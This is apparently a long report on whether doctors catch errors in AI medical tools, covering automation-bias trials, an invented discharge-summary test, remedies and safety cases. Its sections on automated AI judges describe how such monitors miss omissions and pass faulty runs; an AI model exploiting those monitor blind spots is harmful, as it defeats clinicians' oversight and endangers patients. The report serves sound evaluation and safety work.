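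In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors advice that people had written, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the result: inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate regardless of its supposed source. The label "AI" therefore doesn't seem to be what misleads people.

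Explaining an AI model's predictions doesn't reliably protect doctors from its errors. McKnight's Senior Living describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Each clinician read two written cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard model's predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased model's predictions, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Adding explanations did not undo the fall, although University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that they openly showed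 the biased model's reliance on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

### Forty-four physicians with AI training

In April 2026, *NEJM AI* published a randomised trial of chatbot advice that physicians were free to ignore. Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered the design in *Trust or Verify?*, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results.

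In one test, 44 physicians working in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

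Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The main score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The scorers also recorded whether each participant's first-choice diagnosis was correct.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
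| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The figures for the second group average three cases with faulty advice and three with sound advice. If these physicians did as well as the others on the cases with sound advice, they got about 62% right on those with faulty advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), a fall of 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who did, their accuracy fell by roughly 41 points on the cases with faulty advice.

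The preprint attributes the whole 29-point difference to automation bias, but the trial's design doesn't support that, because no group worked without AI. A physician who rejected a wrong recommendation and then worked alone would still score lower than a colleague who received a correct one, because the colleague had help. Some of the difference may therefore come from lacking that help and the rest from following wrong advice, and the trial can't separate the two.

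The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. A safer reading is that physicians with training and access to references still did much worse when the advice contained errors. Ashoo's summary goes further, saying the trial showed that training and access to references made no difference.

### A heart-sound tool that kept getting worse

Advice tools can deteriorate after deployment, such as when patients or equipment change. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice such deterioration. The researchers call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced.

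Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and could replay them as often as they liked. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the second ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong.

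The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, so participants could be right only by rejecting its answer. This means they rejected 58% of the wrong advice and followed the rest. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. In the last block, their final answers were right on 52% of recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The 95% interval for that 13-point gap, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about −2 to 27 points. The experiment therefore gives no sign that judging first helped, although listening and committing to an answer beforehand should have protected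 participants. It is also weak evidence that judging first did harm.

The accuracy of participants' first answers did not change significantly over the four blocks, even though they gave these answers while looking at the same mismatched pictures. Tiredness and confusing pictures are therefore unlikely to explain why the final answers became less accurate. The participants in this group seem to have abandoned correct answers after they saw the AI disagree.

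Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned the tool's decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Average trust in the tool fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Those who judged first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

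So a hospital can't assume that its doctors will report a faulty update. They may reject many wrong answers one at a time and never conclude that the tool has changed. A real decline could be slower than this one and so harder to notice, though a doctor with a patient in the room would also have more information than a sound and a picture.

### Wrong labels that outlasted the evidence

Participants in the heart-sound experiment weren't told the right answers as they went along. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors feedback after every patient, but wrong AI labels still influenced the doctors' conclusions.

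Two online experiments had 105 and 118 participants who said they were doctors. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

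| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The labels influenced which evidence the doctors collected. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients fared without the drug. But missing evidence can't fully explain the doctors' ratings. In the second experiment, the average doctor left 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated. About 13 of them would have recovered, as would about 8 of the 11 who got the drug. The doctors still rated the drug 47 out of 100, even though the recovery rates were the same.

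That overestimate isn't all due to the AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings. In the first experiment, neither doctors' opinions of AI in general nor their views of this one's reliability significantly affected how they used the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors learn to follow established classification systems, usually for good reason, and that the participants knew nothing about the disease that might have made them suspicious. Following the label could therefore have been sensible at first. It is harder to defend after 60 outcomes, although a doctor in practice would rarely see outcomes so quickly or so neatly. The experiments are better evidence about systematic errors, such as a tool that always underestimates a drug's benefit for one group of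 patients, than about a single wrong answer.

### Intensive care physicians who stopped most unsafe doses

The simulation by Festor and colleagues is the main evidence that doctors can catch bad advice. Each of the 38 physicians saw six simulated patients, with a manikin, a bedside chart and a working monitor, and prescribed fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations so that each physician received two unsafe and four safe ones, for a total of 76 unsafe and 152 safe recommendations.

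The intensive care physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (92% counting requests for a senior opinion) and 29% of the safe ones. This gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.5 and a criterion of −0.2. The Chinese general practice trainees had a sensitivity of 0.39 and a criterion of 0.86, so the intensive care physicians were both better at telling good output from bad and much more willing to object.

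If unsafe advice were rare, physicians this ready to object would mostly stop safe recommendations. For example, if 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved as in the simulation would stop 8 of those 10, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. Not all of those 287 objections would be mistakes, because nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis and the physicians' own first prescriptions varied widely. Still, a tool that doctors overrule so often may not be worth having.

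Nineteen of the physicians wore eye-tracking glasses that worked throughout. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the AI's explanations. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew, as a doctor might recognise 25 mg of bisoprolol as too much, without going back to the record. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of whether physicians would notice errors that only the record would reveal.

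Several features of the study's design made physicians more likely to stop unsafe advice. The researchers defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. They acknowledge that this definition may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. The physicians were under no time pressure and had written down their own doses before they saw the AI's. They also knew that the AI had only been tested on past data, and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop its recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically.

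### Which explanations fit the designs

Studies disagree partly because they use different denominators. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists erred by adopting a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so one in ten of its wrong predictions led pathologists into error. The 0.2% mostly reflects how rarely the AI was wrong. Only the one-in-ten figure can be compared with the share of unsafe doses that got past the intensive care physicians.

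The three experiments with individual wrong recommendations differed in several other ways:

| | Wrong advice | Own judgement recorded first | Time | What participants knew about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care simulation | Extreme doses, in a third of cases | Yes | About 7 minutes per case, no limit | Tested only on past data |
| *NEJM AI* trial | Diagnostic errors, in half of cases | Not required | 12.5 minutes per case | General AI training |
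| Heart sounds | "Normal" or "abnormal", wrong half the time overall | By half the participants | Unlimited replays | 96% accurate in validation |

Of the possible explanations for why the experiments disagree, lack of time is the easiest to reject. The physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had more time per case than the intensive care physicians typically used, and participants in the heart-sound experiment could listen to each sound as often as they liked. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, varied time pressure directly and found no change in how often participants gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. This happened in about 7% of cases, and there were few enough of them that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Time pressure may also have made the resulting errors worse, and hurried doctors on a ward may well do worse than any of these participants.

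The frequency of errors doesn't explain the difference in results either. People usually miss more errors when errors are rare, but wrong advice was more common in the heart-sound experiment than in the intensive care simulation.

Having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's advice looks more promising, because the intensive care physicians did this and stopped most of the bad advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians in another study deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. But judging first did not help the heart-sound participants. Recording a first judgement may help a doctor who has good reason to be confident in it, but someone who is unsure whether a faint noise is a murmur has little basis for disagreeing with a tool advertised as 96% accurate.

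What participants know about the tool could therefore affect whether they correct its errors. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The heart-sound participants had the time, authority and means to give a different answer, but what they had been told about the system was no longer true. The intensive care physicians had been cautioned instead. This explanation fits both results, but no experiment here gave two groups the same advice with different descriptions of the tool.

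The choice of measure matters too, because the intensive care physicians were better at stopping unsafe doses than at keeping those doses from influencing their own prescriptions. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and by 0.08 after unsafe advice, which was further from what they had planned. A test that records only whether a doctor refuses an AI's dose will miss this influence, because a doctor may refuse the dose and still be influenced by it.

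The best-supported explanation is how plausible the wrong advice looks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. The errors were the model's own, not inserted by researchers.

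When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%), but those who thought at least one source supported it did so in only 8 of 23 (35%). All of them had judged the case before seeing the AI's answer, so the order of judging can't explain the difference. It is uncertain whether the sources caused it, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and someone already partly persuaded by the AI may have read them more generously.

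The same willingness to be persuaded also raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues resisted wrong advice more often (86%, against 65% in this study) but accepted good advice far less often (10%, against 64%). A hospital that measured only resistance to wrong advice would prefer the dermatologists, even though they gained much less from the tool.

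If plausibility matters this much, a test with absurd errors will overstate how well doctors catch mistakes. A hospital testing an advice tool should include wrong answers that a specialist would find reasonable at first sight, along with any sources or explanations the real tool would show.

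## Reducing missed errors and testing the remedy

In the invented test, doctors missed 40% of the inserted errors, and in eight of ten reviews they failed to restore the patient's apixaban properly. The hospital could respond by changing the tool, the screen, the way doctors work or what it teaches them. ISO 14971 ranks controls in roughly this order, which is also a sensible order for trying remedies because the evidence for training and warnings is the weakest. Whatever the hospital changes, it has to test doctors again, because clinicians can like a remedy that does not improve their accuracy.

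### Preventing the error

Ordinary software could copy the medicines from the medication chart into the draft, which would leave doctors fewer errors to catch. With the mix of errors assumed earlier, 159 of the tool's 300 serious errors a year would get past the doctors, and 132 of those would be missing medicines or wrong doses. Copying the list could remove nearly all of the 132, whereas halving the doctors' miss rate for every kind of error would stop only about 80. The copied list would still be wrong whenever the chart was wrong, and the AI-written narrative could contradict the list.

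Some omissions happen because the tool never receives the information. The medical reference service epocrates reports that in the Stanford pilot of AI-drafted summaries, many of the missing items were events that occurred after the tool wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes. The hospital could set the tool to refresh the draft when the doctor opens it, and ask the supplier to connect the missing sources.

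Better instructions to the model seem to help less. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents that contained uncertain diagnoses. When the models summarised or revised the documents, they presented about two in five of the uncertain diagnoses they kept as definite. More cautious instructions reduced this only slightly.

The hospital can also narrow the tool's use, for example by excluding patients with very long stays. Doctors would then have to write those patients' summaries themselves, which probably take the longest to write.

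### Links from each statement to its source

Two doctors in the invented test noticed the wrong bisoprolol dose but replaced it with another wrong dose from memory. A link from the dose to the medication chart would have made the right dose easier to find. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used this idea in *Traceable Text*, linking phrases in AI-written summaries to the matching passages of the source.

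In a newer version, the clinician clicks on a sentence and the original note opens beside it, with the matching sentence highlighted. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tried this with 46 clinicians and medical students, who gave it a usability score of 86 out of 100 and said it made checking easier. The researchers did not measure whether the participants caught more errors.

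To build its links, this software converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then matches it to the source sentence with the most similar numbers. If the similarity is at least 0.70 on a scale with a maximum of 1, the software classes the statement as verified. But "bisoprolol 25 mg once a day" and "bisoprolol 2.5 mg once a day" differ by a single character, so the software could easily class the wrong dose as verified. A doctor would still see the difference after clicking on the link, but might not click if the software showed only a "verified" label.

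In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to its source notes. They took 9.5 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.3 without it, and answered 86.7% of questions correctly with it and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The physicians valued the references, but they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. No physician had a summary without references, so the study can't isolate the effect of the references.

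Links may not save much time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI drafts that paired the text with charts of the patient's data. They found the information easily, but their reviews took as long as before because they still had to check everything. At NYU Langone, Small and colleagues found fabrications in AI summaries that residents had edited. The hospital has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to a source, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Repeating the residents' test with the links would show whether they help.

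When a draft omits a drug, there is no sentence about it for the doctor to click on. To reveal omissions, the screen has to begin with the patient's record, for example by listing every drug on the chart and highlighting each one that the draft starts, stops or changes. If the draft left out apixaban, the drug would appear as "stopped", and the doctor would have to agree or disagree.

### Marking uncertainty

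A tool can also show how likely its output is to be right, so that clinicians check the doubtful parts more carefully. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found only two studies that had tested this. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnostic performance overall, but clinicians did worse when the certainty shown was very high.

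The team behind the *NEJM AI* trial of faulty chatbot advice has since tested an uncertainty display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. The researchers randomly assigned one group of physicians to see only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three AI models of different families.

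Physicians with the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, errors in half of the cases had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the display may recover a useful part of that loss, though the two trials used different physicians and models. The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure.

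Half of the advice in this trial was wrong, so physicians had good reason to pay attention to the lights. On a ward where 97% of drafts are sound, nearly every light would be green, and doctors might start signing green-lit drafts without checking them. A hospital that tests such a display should include some drafts that have serious errors but show a green light.

### Automated checkers

An automated checker compares the AI tool's output with the patient's record and flags possible errors before the clinician signs. Some checkers apply fixed rules, such as "every dose must match the chart". Others are AI judges, which are language models that assess another system's work. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's study in which clinicians without help flagged errors in 6.2% of notes, while a calibrated AI judge flagged them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the extra findings could be false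 alarms.

In a study published in November 2026, Ghafouri tested six AI judges on 416 faulty runs, each a copy of a correct run with one error inserted. The runs came from AI systems that looked up results and placed orders in simulated patient records. Each score below is again the share of faulty runs the judge flagged minus the share of correct runs it flagged.

The judges' average score rose by 0.39 when they saw the record's actual responses as well as the list of actions. Even then, a majority of the judges flagged only 35% of the cases in which a system misreported a value from the record, an error much like a wrong dose in a summary. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations that judges gave for passing a run as safe, and in nine of them the judge had acknowledged that the value contradicted the record.

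MedGemma, the only judge with medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while each of the other five judges caught all nine. The best single judge scored 0.81, and combining all six raised the score only to 0.85 because their errors largely overlapped.

False alarms are another problem. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. That share would rise to about half at the invented hospital's error rate of 3%, and to 63% at a rate of 5%. Doctors may stop reading the warnings if half of them are false.

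#### Omissions

AI judges are especially weak at noticing what a note leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI judge designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs (guessing would give 50%). When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63%. Rewording the instructions or asking the same judge eight times did not produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues think a model asked "is anything missing?" has no text to check.

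The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A cheaper version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes, so it still passed nearly two thirds of the incomplete ones. Both versions failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere.

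*OmitEHR* instead proposes likely omissions for a clinician to review. Its developers trained a model on 3,500 past hospital stays to predict which sentences of a record doctors include in their summaries. For a new patient, the software picks the 100 most likely sentences and uses a language model to find those the draft doesn't cover. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

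In the clinicians' review of 25 summaries, at least one of the two reviewers confirmed 56% of the software's top ten suggestions, but both confirmed only 28%. A doctor might dismiss between four and seven of every ten. The clinicians did not search whole records for other omissions, so nobody knows what share of omissions the software found. The software also learns from what doctors have written, so it may overlook facts that they habitually forget.

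#### Whether flags change what clinicians do

*CARE* flags both fabrications and omissions, and its developers tested it with clinicians. The software sets its thresholds on documents with known errors, so that the share of errors it fails to flag stays below a chosen limit. At a limit of 15%, it flagged about eight sentences per AI-written discharge summary at one hospital as possible fabrications. To control omissions, it flagged 236 of the 359 sentences in the average source record for review, so clinicians would still have to read about two thirds of the record.

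Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with flags from an earlier version of the software. Coverage of omissions, the headline result, rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with flags. But this measure counts an omission as covered if the software flagged it, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The share of omissions that clinicians marked themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. They edited flagged sentences no more often than unflagged ones. With or without flags, their editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points and reviews took about 11 minutes. Only 17.7% of the omission flags were correct.

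The flags therefore pointed out many more omissions, but there was no sign that the final summaries improved. A hospital that tests a checker should score the final summaries that doctors sign, because a flag protects patients only if the doctor acts on it.

### When two checks are better than one

Suppose a ward pharmacist reads each summary after the doctor has signed it, and the pharmacist also misses 40% of serious errors. If the pharmacist's misses are independent of the doctor's, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of these errors, so 48 of 300 errors a year would get through instead of 120.

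Now suppose that half of the errors are easy and half are hard. Each reader misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, which still averages 40%. Both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the easy errors and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. That lets 75 errors through. In general,

share missed by both = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates, and the covariance measures how far the readers tend to miss the same errors. It is 0 for independent readers and 0.09 in this example.

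*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a classic software engineering experiment from 1986, in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as one would expect if some inputs are harder than others.

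Ghafouri's results fit the same pattern. The six judges caught 84% of the errors on average. If their misses had been independent, a majority of at least four would have flagged about 94% of them, but it flagged only 87%. Combining that majority with a rule-based checker worked far better. The rules missed 29% of errors and the majority missed 13%, so both would have missed 3.8% if their misses were independent, and both actually missed 3%. The rules caught every skipped laboratory test but no wrong codes, while the majority caught every wrong code. The study can't show how many false alarms the rules would add, because Ghafouri included a correct run only if it passed those rules.

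A checker can also make the doctor less careful. In the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues, participants missed 49% of errors without software and 78% when the software failed to warn them. Suppose a checker flags 80% of the hospital's 300 serious errors and doctors correct all of those. If they still miss 40% of the remaining 60, 24 errors go uncorrected. If their miss rate on those 60 instead rises to 64%, the same proportional increase as in Lyell's study, 38 do. The checker would still be worth having, but multiplying its miss rate by the doctors' original miss rate would exaggerate its benefit.

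For advice tools, Amoei and colleagues propose measuring the overlap in errors directly. Clinicians diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases without help, the model diagnoses the same cases, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

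They suggest turning a tool down if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times what would be expected if the errors were independent. That limit is hard for one hospital to use because, by their calculation, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no published count of this kind from a hospital that was about to deploy a tool.

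### Changing the procedure

Amoei and colleagues also want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This did not help in the heart-sound experiment. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little if they saw them afterwards. Judging first could therefore make doctors benefit less from good advice, even if it protects them from bad advice.

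If clinicians do judge first, the AI shouldn't see their answer, because an AI that copies it is of little use as a second opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The AI gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

For the discharge-summary tool, a short checklist is more practical. A question such as "Does the chart list an anticoagulant, and is it in the summary?" gives the doctor something definite to look for. A list of facts helped the AI judges in a similar way, but the checklist's effect on doctors is untested. At 20 seconds per draft, checking 10,000 summaries a year would take about 56 hours. Doctors could tick the box without looking, so testers should compare the ticks with the log of opened pages.

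Having a second reader takes much more time. At five minutes each, checking 10,000 summaries a year would take a pharmacist 833 hours. Limiting the second check to the one patient in ten who takes an anticoagulant would cut this to 83 hours. The pharmacist should work from the medication chart, because someone who only reads the signed summary will tend to miss the same omissions as the doctor.

### Training and warnings

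Training has had discouraging results, though it is cheap and easy to add. The physicians misled by faulty advice in the *NEJM AI* trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scoping review on AI-assisted decisions found one study in which knowledge of AI had no effect on performance and another in which it worsened it. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial with medical students in which cognitive forcing, a way of prompting people to question their first diagnosis, failed to reduce errors.

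Training on a tool's specific errors may work better than general training. William Small, who led the New York study, told Becker's Hospital Review that users need to know what types of error AI makes and how convincing it can be. For example, doctors know where to look if they are told that the tool sometimes leaves out drugs that the ward paused. A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't give them this guidance, and it may also lead them to introduce errors into more drafts that were correct.

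### What happens after a clinician rejects an output

With some tools, the user can reject an output and ask the AI to try again. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested how well AI systems recover from such a rejection. The systems worked through real and published cases, receiving new evidence at each stage and deciding on diagnoses, tests and treatment. The researchers stopped each run at its first serious error and continued it with different kinds of feedback, including a bare instruction to reconsider and an explanation of the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Clinicians rated what happened after 150 of these errors.

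| | Bare rejection | Correction with clinical content |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next step | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two steps | 19.7% | 30.2% |

After a correction with clinical content, only 39.6% of the runs recovered safely, meaning that the system fixed the error, made a defensible decision and did not create a new unsafe problem within two steps. In another 21.4%, the system fixed the error and then made a new unsafe decision. The corrections themselves were seldom at fault. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying a correction after new evidence had made it outdated.

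The researchers prepared these corrections in advance and screened them. A doctor in a hurry might give the AI less information, or the wrong information, so recovery could be worse in practice.

This is a reason to let doctors edit the dose directly in the discharge-summary tool. If they ask for a new draft instead, the software should highlight every change, because the tool may correct the bisoprolol dose but omit the follow-up X-ray. Testers should compare the whole signed summary with the record, since a correct dose doesn't show that the rest of the summary is still right.

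### Testing the new version

Suppose the hospital adds the list that shows apixaban as "stopped". It could give the same ten doctors the same 20 drafts again, but they would remember the errors from their interviews. It could instead use new patients and compare the result with the original 60% correction rate, but the new patients might simply be easier. A fair comparison tests the old and new versions side by side on fresh cases:

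1. The testers fix the design of the new version and decide what size of improvement would justify its cost.
2. They write new patients and insert the same kinds of error, of the same size as before. Two clinicians again confirm each error and its correction.
3. They assign doctors at random to the old or the new version. All the doctors see the same patients and get the same instructions, interruptions and amount of time.
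4. They include cases in which the remedy itself fails, such as an error that the checker doesn't flag or a correct statement that it does.
5. They compare correction rates for each kind of error, false rejections and time per draft.

Each doctor could use both versions, which would require fewer doctors. But a doctor who has just used the new list may keep looking for stopped drugs in the old version, which would hide some of the new list's benefit. Doctors who took part in the first test are also poor participants, because they know that the drafts contain planted errors.

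The number of doctors needed depends on the size of the improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the overall correction rate from 60% to 80%, the hospital needs about 82 independent results for each version. With four errors per doctor and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, it needs 33 doctors per version. Testing a remedy aimed at one error can require far fewer. If the new list raised the share of doctors who restore apixaban from 20% to 80%, about a dozen doctors per version would probably be enough.

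Automated checkers are easier to retest, because the hospital can rerun paired cases like Ghafouri's after each update without involving clinicians. It should keep some pairs secret from the supplier, much as Fox and colleagues withheld 151 pairs while refining their prompts. It should also set the checker's threshold using its own drafts, because none of the thresholds carried over when Fox and colleagues moved their judges from constructed notes to notes from commercial scribes.

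Retesting the checker alone doesn't show how doctors will respond to its new pattern of flags and misses. Amoei and colleagues recommend a new audit after every material version change, and acknowledge that this will be hardest where suppliers update often. After each update, the hospital should first check a fresh sample of drafts for new kinds of error, then test doctors on any that could cause serious harm.

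## Deciding whether to release the tool

In England, the hospital's Clinical Safety Officer has to sign off the discharge-summary tool before doctors may use it for real patients. The officer should not sign off the version that the ten doctors tested, because they corrected only 60% of its serious errors and the hospital had set a minimum of 80% before the test. The hospital could still restrict the tool, ask the supplier to redesign it, or try it under closer supervision, and the officer has to justify the choice in a safety case.

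### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has five parts. The claim is a statement of how safe the system is. The evidence is test results, audits and similar findings, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. The context is the version, users and setting that the claim covers. The assumptions are statements that the authors rely on but haven't shown to be true. Engineers often draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

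The practice comes from industries where one accident can kill many people. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this law in 1992. Operators then had to identify their own major hazards and show the regulator that they had controlled them, not just follow detailed rules.

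A safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it assumed that an AI tool was safe because doctors have always checked what they sign.

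### Where the threshold comes from

The hospital's limit is 60 missed serious errors a year. Suppose it audited old discharge summaries that doctors had written without AI and found a serious error in 1% of them. At that rate, 10,000 summaries would include 100 with a serious error. The hospital decided that the tool should not raise this total, so it allowed for 60 summaries in which doctors miss the tool's error and 40 in which they make a correct draft wrong.

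If *L* is the number of missed errors the hospital will accept, *N* the number of summaries and *e* the share of drafts with a serious error,

required correction rate = 1 − *L* ÷ (*N* × *e*).

| Drafts with a serious error | Serious errors in 10,000 drafts | Correction rate needed to miss no more than 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 60 | 0% |
| 1.6% | 160 | 63% |
| 3% | 300 | 80% |
| 5.6% | 560 | 89% |

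The hospital's best estimate of the tool's error rate is 3%, but its sample of 300 drafts is consistent with rates from 1.6% to 5.6%. Even if the true rate is 1.6%, the 60% of errors that doctors caught is too low.

The hospital could meet a yearly limit by using the tool for half as many patients, without reducing the risk to each one, so it also needs a limit per summary, which here is 0.6%. It should also keep the separate requirement from its hazard log that doctors restore a missing anticoagulant in at least 95% of cases. Otherwise, good results on easy errors could offset bad results on that one.

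### The hospital's safety case

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When doctors check the tool's drafts, no more than 60 of 10,000 summaries a year leave the hospital with a serious error that the tool made |
| Context | The tested version of the tool; junior doctors on the hospital's own wards, with the full record available and other summaries waiting |
| Argument | The tool makes a serious error in about 300 of 10,000 drafts. If doctors correct at least 80% of these errors, no more than 60 remain |
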